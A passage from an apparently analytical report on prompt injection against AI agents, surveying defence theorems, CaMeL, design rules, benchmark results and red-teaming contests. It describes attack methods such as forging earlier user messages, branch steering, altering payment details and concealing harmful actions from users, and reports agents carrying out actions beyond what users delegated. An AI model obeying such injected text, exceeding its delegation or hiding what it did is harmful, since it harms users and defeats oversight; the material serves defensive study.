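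The theorem also doesn't show how much harm follows. If one in 1,000 indistinguishable requests is forged, the company would have to refuse 999 honest claims to avoid paying the forged one. Most companies would probably pay the small claims and phone someone about the large ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user asked only for something such as a summary, and the attacker had to get the assistant to send an email. Unrevised attacks worked in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model rewrote them using feedback, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, they worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread.

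Text classifiers were little help with this kind of deception. Two versions of Meta's PromptGuard ranked unrevised emails that claimed a false authorisation as more suspicious than near-identical emails without the false claim 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test favoured the attacker, who had read the assistant's instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send email without asking whenever it judged that appropriate. More importantly, writing a summary doesn't require sending email, so an action check comparing the proposed call with the user's request could have blocked it. The 96.7% therefore measures a model's poor judgement more than an unavoidable trade-off.

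Better information also reduced mistakes when there was no attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7% once it had seen the same person make several legitimate requests. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 wrongly emailed outsiders in 34% of scenarios, but in none after the user said that external messages needed approval. The number of cases that remain ambiguous therefore depends partly on how people set up the agent.

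### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a different kind of limit. They consider a wrapper, a function D that receives each prompt x and passes a possibly altered prompt D(x) to the model. A score f(x) measures how unsafe the model's behaviour on x is, and anything below a threshold τ counts as safe. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- **Continuity.** Similar prompts have similar scores, and the wrapper turns similar prompts into similar prompts.
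- **Preserved usefulness.** The wrapper leaves safe prompts alone, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **A connected space.** The prompts form one piece, with no gap between the safe ones and the rest.

If some prompts are safe and others unsafe, no such wrapper can bring every prompt below the threshold.

For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it also has to leave 0.5 unchanged, so that prompt reaches the model with a score exactly at the threshold. In a general space, connectedness guarantees that the safe region has a boundary where this happens.

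One prompt exactly at the threshold is a very small failure, and it may be harmless if the model's behaviour there is still acceptable. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result under further conditions. Let z be a prompt at the edge that the wrapper leaves alone, K the most by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the most by which it can change the score per unit of distance it moves a prompt. Any prompt x with

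f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) × distance(x, z)

then stays unsafe after the wrapper has done its work. If the score rises steeply enough near z, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. If it rises gently, there may be no such region.

Few real guard layers meet the theorem's assumptions. A classifier that withholds text scoring above a threshold makes a sudden jump, which the continuity assumption rules out. In the simple case, a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and replaces everything else with 0 is complete and preserves usefulness. PromptGuard and PIGuard work roughly like this, although their false alarms also keep them from fully preserving usefulness. PromptArmor deletes suspicious passages, which is also a jump. Action checks such as MELON and AttriGuard fall outside the theorem because they evaluate tool calls. The closest fit would be a rewriter that softens suspicious text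 gradually and leaves harmless text unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues mention input classifiers as a target in their introduction, but their statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers, blocklists, output filters, combinations of defences and human review. It also excludes safety training and changes to the model itself.

Real text is discrete, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts. It shows that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. But, as they acknowledge, a filter is supposed to do this when it replaces an attack with harmless text.

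Their own experiment shows how much depends on continuity. They placed prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirectly each asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority. Without a defence, 66 of the 82 occupied squares were unsafe. A simulated defence that could make jumps of up to eight squares left no unsafe squares. The prompts asked for harmful content, so the experiment was closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection through an email.

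### Defence by design

The main reply to all these arguments is to rely less on detection. If untrusted text can't trigger a dangerous action, recognising the attack matters less. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can use tools and another that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

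*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a short program that will read the channel, extract the address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
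3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the chat messages, so it inherits their label.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy that someone wrote in advance checks the tool, the details of the call and their labels. It then allows or denies the call.

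Now suppose an attacker's post in the channel contains an instruction to forward private files. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding files, and the program contains no such step. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. The guarantee holds however persuasive the attacker's wording is, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy.

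The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address for Bob. Action checks handle false facts like this badly. CaMeL's labels help, since a policy could use them to refuse to message any address from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so that policy would also stop the user's task. The trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe remains, and whoever writes the policy now has to settle it.

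Agents also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any tool results. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the steps are in text that the privileged model can't read.

Estimates of how many AgentDojo benchmark tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) later reported that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw, a rival system. SecureClaw's designers ran that comparison, using an adapted version of CaMeL. Set-up probably explains part of the variation, since Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding the exact format of each tool's output to that tool's description.

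CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many businesses would still find a 13.4-point loss hard to accept.

### What CaMeL leaves open

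An attack can succeed without any forbidden tool call. In the earlier example of a marketing email that hides a contract deadline, CaMeL should prevent the agent from marking the deadline email as read, because checking for urgent messages doesn't require that. But if the quarantined model reads the messages together, the attacker could still make it leave the deadline out of its summary. The user would again conclude that nothing was urgent, though the deadline email would stay unread.

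Tallam and Miller point out several other gaps in CaMeL. It trusts the user's request, but the user may paste an attacker's text into it. Secrets can leak indirectly, for example when the number of web requests an agent makes depends on a confidential figure. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent directed two others, one that read a database and one that sent messages. All three ran CaMeL. The database contained details of job applicants and a planted instruction, which the coordinator's planner never saw. But the coordinator's program copied the database text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants'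 details to the attacker.

The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter enforce the separation. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and zero with the remedy in place.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. A quarantined model looked at the screen and reported whether, say, a cookie notice was visible, and the interpreter chose the branch.

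Foerster and colleagues report that their defence keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them when it had five attempts at each and needed to succeed only once. On a single attempt, it completed 31, or 28%.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent's program already includes a step for dealing with cookie notices. The agent therefore clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. They tried to catch such attacks by checking the page's underlying code and by consulting a second model, but versions of the attack got past both, and broader checks made the agent much less useful.

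### The Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild much of an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding what an agent may do. Until someone can detect prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

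Meta's example is an assistant that receives a spam email telling it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs an assistant that reads untrusted mail, has access to private data and can send mail to outsiders, so removing any one of these properties prevents it. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keep it in a test environment with no real data, restrict outgoing mail to trusted recipients, or have a person approve each draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once should work only with human approval or some other reliable check.

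The rule is easy to apply, but it concerns only the most serious outcomes. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answers, and that users may approve requests blindly. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that blind approval is a serious problem. The rule also excludes an assistant many people want, one that reads strangers' emails, knows the user's affairs and replies without supervision. Meta accepts that some popular uses will fit the rule poorly.

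Other design rules also give up some of an agent's capability for security. David C relays a suggestion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by researchers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and elsewhere that describes patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

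### Implications for a forecast

These arguments concern whether a defence can be perfect, but a forecast of successful attacks depends on how often defences fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies equally to strong and weak models. Yet when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 test cases without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. Adaptive attacks would probably do better against GPT-5.5 than these fixed ones did. Even so, the theorem is compatible with both results, so it can't be used to predict which will be typical in five years.

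The theory is more informative about the kind of attack to expect. As models learn to resist obvious injected instructions, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to turn to forged approvals and other false context. If they are right, detectors that analyze only text will lose effectiveness faster than checks that can use the user's request or a trusted record.

These arguments may or may not reduce spending on filters. Buyers don't require perfection, and nearly every email provider runs a spam filter even though all such filters miss some spam. But a company convinced that filtering can't be perfect may instead spend its money on limiting what agents can do. David C recommends such ordinary software safeguards over relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and suggests that some systems shouldn't use language models at all. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*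 (2026) likewise tells companies to verify that each agent stays within the bounds of its task.

Guard layers are still useful alongside defence by design. Foerster and colleagues returned to detection to deal with branch steering, and Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually take over some of the approvals its rule requires. Developers may also be slow to adopt defence by design. SQL injection was still rising years after programmers had a good remedy, and CaMeL reduces function far more than a parameterised query does. Adding a detector to an agent already in use is much easier than rebuilding the agent, so demand for detectors will probably continue for some years even if isolation is the better defence.

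## What benchmark experiments show

Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks with automatic scoring, to measure how often guard layers fail and how much ordinary work they disrupt.

### How a benchmark run works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the benchmark's four applications from simulated tools that read and change invented data, such as an inbox or a bank account. In one banking case, the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants money sent to a different account. A run goes like this:

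1. The software loads the invented account and the bill, and puts the attack in data that the agent has to read to do its task.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it until it gives a final answer.
3. A short program inspects the answer and the account to decide whether the agent paid the bill.
4. A second program checks whether the agent sent money to the attacker.

Ordinary code does the scoring because an injection that fools the agent could also fool a language model acting as judge.

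The benchmark reports the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate. The first two scores matter because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same application. This produced 629 test cases in 2024 and now produces 949, with all the extra cases in the office workspace. They probably come from *agentdojo inspect*, an extension in the US government's data catalogue that added attacks aimed at mass data theft. The workspace now accounts for 59% of the cases, up from 38%, so averages from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

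In the first tests, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% once Debenedetti and colleagues added a detector. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried.

Other early benchmarks were less demanding than AgentDojo, whose tasks average about 3.5 steps and require the agent to choose the tool calls that lead it to the injected text. InjecAgent gives the model one prepared tool result and checks what it does next. Agent Security Bench covers ten kinds of application, but its tasks also average one step. WASP, from 2025, tests agents that use websites.

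### Blocked attacks and lost tasks

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested five attacks against five defences on all 949 cases, using four models: Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows averages across the four models for the paper's own attack, which was generally the strongest. An attack stays hidden if the agent's final answer doesn't reveal it.

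| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded and stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 29.1% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 44.4% | 29.7% |
| Warning the model about injected instructions | 37.9% | 21.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Task Shield (action check) | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| ProtectAI (text classifier) | 8.9% | 5.9% |

The two guard layers outside the main model cut the average success rate of attacks by more than three quarters. Measures that only change what the model reads reduced it much less, and delimiters didn't help at all. Results varied widely between models, with attacks getting past Task Shield in 4% of cases on GPT-4o mini and 20% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

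ProtectAI's classifier looks like the best choice on these figures, but it looks much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark that puts more weight on completed tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well defences work, for two reasons. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. Its tool results also rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence loses little by removing every instruction it finds.

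All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. They take 7.1 steps on average. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.2% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
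| Spotlighting | 27.6% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| Tool Filter | 4.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly all attacks, but they also blocked the helpful instructions. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools before the task begins and often left out ones the agent needed later. Progent can update its rules about tool use during a task, but it set them badly when there were many tools. DRIFT starts with a plan and has a model review departures from it. Among the defences that stopped nearly all attacks, it left the agent most able to do its tasks. CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, so it couldn't do any of these tasks.

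A company whose agents mostly do predictable work would lose less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on AgentDojo itself, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half, while Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues also told their agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. Many commercial agents would stop to ask, which could prevent some of these attacks but would slow the work.

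Training the model to ignore injected instructions is an alternative to adding a guard layer. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained this way, completed 55% of tasks on AgentDyn, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded, the best balance of usefulness and security in the study. But ordinary Llama completed only 10% of the tasks. Security training alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, so the two versions probably differ in other ways too.

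### Attacks that older tests miss

The usual attack success rate counts both attacks that the user can see and attacks that stay hidden. On Llama, Lee and colleagues' attack and an older one, ChatInject, both succeeded in about 32% of cases. The new attack stayed hidden in 23.8% of all cases and ChatInject in 2.6%.

The difference comes mostly from what the agent does last. Its final answer tends to describe its most recent action, so an agent that finishes with the attacker's task often mentions that task to the user. If the attack steers the agent back to the user's request, the answer usually doesn't mention the attacker's task. Nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks that got past Task Shield were hidden from the user in this way, so users can't be relied on to catch what Task Shield misses. GPT-4o judged which answers revealed the attack, and its labels agreed well with those of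 human reviewers on a sample. Users who can watch each step would have a better chance of noticing an attack.

AgentDojo's standard attack is meant to make the agent take an extra action. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that leave the action alone and change one of its details, such as the account that receives a payment. The researchers built 144 pairs of cases, each pair using the same user task with and without an attack. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that the agent carried out. With no defence, 93% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3.6-27B and 58% on GPT-4o.

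MELON and AttriGuard blocked nearly all fixed attacks in He and colleagues' tests, but here attacks succeeded against MELON in 79% of cases on Qwen and 43% on GPT-4o, and against AttriGuard in 74% and 47%, respectively. These attacks, like the doctor's false address, contain no command for the defenses to detect.

CaMeL held the success rate of these attacks to about 2% or less on both models, but it completed only 44% of harmless tasks on Qwen and 40% on GPT-4o, compared with 90% and 82% for the undefended agents. The researchers' own defence, AuthorityFlow, decides which sources may settle which details before it examines a tool call, then traces each value in the call back to its source. For example, it may accept an account number from a payee record but not from a comment. With AuthorityFlow, attacks succeeded in 9% of cases on Qwen and 6% on GPT-4o, and the agents completed 83% and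 74% of harmless tasks. Blocking a bad value often left the user's task unfinished. On Qwen, the agent completed 27% of tasks under attack with blocking alone, and 58% when an extra step looked for the right value. Since the team designed both the defence and the test, AuthorityFlow's lead over the other defences may be smaller on other benchmarks.

The older tests also omit forged approvals. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that maintains computer networks by reading tickets, alerts and logs and then choosing one tool. Of its 130 scenarios, 40 contain crude commands, 40 contain plausible claims such as a manager's approval or an emergency, and 40 are harmless. In the other 10, the agent should make a risky change because someone really has approved it.

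With no defence, three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the attack runs. Spotlighting reduced this to 18%, and a second model that never saw the untrusted text reduced it to 10%. Banning the tool that changes network settings reduced it to 5% but also blocked all the approved changes. The best defence, a rule that looked up the approval in a separate record, stopped every unsafe action in 240 attack runs and allowed every approved change.

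That zero is partly a result of the benchmark's design, which uses the same record to decide whether a risky change is safe. It also depends on the attacker being unable to alter the record. Still, the experiment shows that a trusted record can defeat forged approvals like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example. Each run ends after one tool call, so the experiment doesn't cover longer attacks.

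Agents are also more vulnerable when users leave decisions to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. Against undefended GPT-4o mini, the standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user gave every detail, 64% when the agent had to find some details itself, and 88% when the user asked it to do whatever a document or list required. Two defenses, Progent and DRIFT, kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% even in the last group. They did this largely by allowing only tools that read data, which would also block many actions a user might include in such a document or list.

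### Combining guard layers

If each guard layer misses some attacks, an obvious response is to add more layers. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences in 66 arrangements of up to four defences each. In the main experiment, they ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested each arrangement on the same 40 harmless runs and 240 attacked ones.

The undefended agent completed 80% of the harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded in 13.3% of cases. Delimiters and Tool Filter together cut attack success to 0.4%, or one case in 240, while the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. With both defenses, the agent also used 40% fewer tokens than it did undefended.

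A stack of four defences did far worse. It combined spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield and CommandSans, which removes command-like text from tool results. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only two of its 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the layers. One layer might remove evidence that the next needed to approve a tool call, or add markers that corrupted a file's identifier. Fixing these interactions raised completion to 35%.

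Guard layers can also slow an agent down. Task Shield and CommandSans together stopped every fixed attack, but the average harmless run took more than 15 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the undefended agent.

The extra layers did not help against attacks tailored to each arrangement either. Chen and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded in 8% of cases against both the pair and the four-layer stack. On this evidence, a company should test the whole combination before buying another layer. Even the successful pair may suit only predictable work, because it relies on Tool Filter, and GPT-4o completed only 8% of AgentDyn tasks with that filter in place.

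### Changing one thing at a time

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the studies usually differ in several ways. If one team tests an old model with emails and another tests a new model with web pages, a gap between their results could come from the model, the entry point or the attack text. Chen and colleagues changed only the defences in their main experiment to avoid this problem. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares two routes of attack on 13 models, using the same AgentDojo task suites and scoring rules for both.

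Lee and colleagues did something similar with attack texts, adding to existing attacks only the part that steers the agent back to the user's task. For ChatInject on Llama, the share of cases with a hidden success rose from 2.6% to 26.3%. Because nothing else had changed, the added part almost certainly caused the increase, which a simple ranking of attacks couldn't have shown.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, presents an adaptive "isolated-variable" method from a study of 14 models. Adapting the attack to each model makes it harder to isolate a variable, because each model then faces different text. The tester can still hold the attacker's effort constant by using the same starting texts, feedback and number of tries. A buyer may well care more about how models compare under equal effort, but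 such a test can't show which feature of the text made the difference.

A nine-minute magazine article can explain such a method, but to check it, outsiders need the exact model versions, the instructions given to the attacking program, the number of attempts and the logs of each run. These details are especially important in an adaptive test, because a weak attacker makes every model look safe. Without them, the 14-model study is more useful as a suggestion for how to test than as evidence of how often attacks succeed. AgentDojo's code is public, so anyone can rerun it.

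### Why fixed attack sets age

AgentDojo's standard attack, a message telling the agent that it must do another task first, has been public since 2024. Li and colleagues based their main comparison on older models because they think developers have probably trained newer ones, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on similar attacks.

Benchmark scores can't show how well a guard layer works if the model already resists the standard attack without one. Ma and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any guard layer added to that model would get a near-perfect security score, even if it did nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5 has the same problem, since no attack succeeded in 949 cases.

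Defences can also overfit to known attacks. To test for this, Ma and colleagues had another language model revise the injected text over six rounds, based only on which versions had worked. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28% against PIGuard and from 13% to 33% against DataFilter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rate against PIGuard was only 4.6%. CaMeL also resisted the revised attacks well.

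*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against defences, including PIGuard and MELON, that had scored well on fixed attacks. Part of the increase comes from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

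Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw the problem and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many later studies used the standard attack anyway, probably because it takes less work and makes results easy to compare. Developers' own tests may become outdated in the same way. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

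Newer benchmarks use harder tasks and new attacks. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in making that claim, but it is consistent with older tests, where attacks now score near zero against strong models.

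### What a falling score can show

Suppose a share s of real attacks resembles the benchmark's attack and succeeds at rate t, while the rest succeed at rate n. The overall success rate is then

R = s·t + (1 − s)·n.

Suppose half of all attacks use the method a benchmark tests and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half use different methods and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is then 30%. If training stops every attack that uses the tested method and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to 10%. If attackers then switch entirely to the other methods, it rises to 20%. The success rate on the benchmark would have fallen from 40% to zero, but the real rate would have fallen by only a third, from 30% to 20%.

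The benchmark measures how often published attacks succeed. It gives little information about how often new attacks would succeed, and none about how quickly attackers will switch to them. A falling score is good evidence that copying a published attack no longer works on the model tested. That has some value, because it stops people who can't write a better attack themselves.

Some newer models also appear to resist attacks other than the published ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a search program to write new attacks for 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and goals. The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models also didn't transfer to GPT-5. Memorising AgentDojo's standard message can't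 easily explain GPT-5's resistance, since the attacks were new. But stronger attacking models wrote more effective injections, so the 5% could rise as attackers get better models.

Attack success rates can also fall without any improvement in judgement. The ProtectAI classifier nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDyn by stopping almost all work, and some early models had low rates because they weren't capable enough to do what the attacker wanted. A lower attack success rate is therefore much more convincing if the agent still completes as many tasks as before.

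The choice of models is probably the biggest weakness in using these comparisons to forecast demand. Guard layers reduce risk by large amounts mainly on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small open models, where simple attacks still work. A guard layer can't remove 30 percentage points of risk from a model that starts at 0.3%. It could still be worth buying for a newer model if it stops altered payment details or forged approvals, but most of the products tested were built to find injected instructions instead.

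## What human and automated red-teaming shows

Red-teaming, unlike a fixed benchmark, produces new attacks. People or programs with permission to attack a system keep trying new texts until one works, so the results depend on the attackers' skill and how long they keep trying, as well as on the system.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Much of the public evidence comes from contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people spent a month trying to make agents break their rules. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only attacks placed in text that the agent fetches. The security company Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, and Dziemian and colleagues published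 the results in March 2026.

The Arena lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the agent was partway through a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read.

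In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, one of which the attacker wrote. The attacker wants the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review is up.

To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harm and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the target action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and every score had to be above 7. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these checks. Several developers of the tested models had helped design the scenarios, but participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't easily favour one.

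### Success rates

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so this rate includes trial runs. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 13% succeeded.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks saved from the Arena now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The contest is therefore a poor guide to which model to buy today, but it is still useful for comparing kinds of attack.

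The concealment rule lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 even more than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude hid only about a quarter of its harmful actions, so including the ones it didn't hide raises its rate to roughly 2% of attempts. The higher rate is the relevant one for a payment that nobody can reverse, because finding out afterwards doesn't help the user much.

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on computer-using agents and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suggest the models may have seen similar material in safety training. The order varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

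More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the link was weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates for 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The developer's training methods probably matter more than general ability, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

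For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. The growth should have slowed if participants had been running out of weaknesses, but the organisers removed only exact copies, so exploiting an old weakness with different wording counted as another success. The counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered texts that worked in many scenarios. The steady growth therefore shows that further attempts kept succeeding, but not that participants could have kept finding new attacks indefinitely.

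Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 techniques. Text imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals least often, at 1.6%. Most of the others fell between 3% and 4%, so the choice of technique mattered much less than the choice of model. The result for imitated reasoning fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking largely by style. However, most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, and the technique may work differently when they reason.

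### Transfer between models

To test whether models share weaknesses, Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They then ran all 2,679 on the 13 original models and two others, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that can't process images. The table shows some of the results.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
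|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% on a rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that beat strong models exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks exploit gaps that better training has already closed.

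That explanation is plausible, but the scenarios may account for part of the pattern. The 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came from a minority of the scenarios, and those scenarios may be easier to attack whichever model is running. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model and try it on another. With only 44 attacks, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

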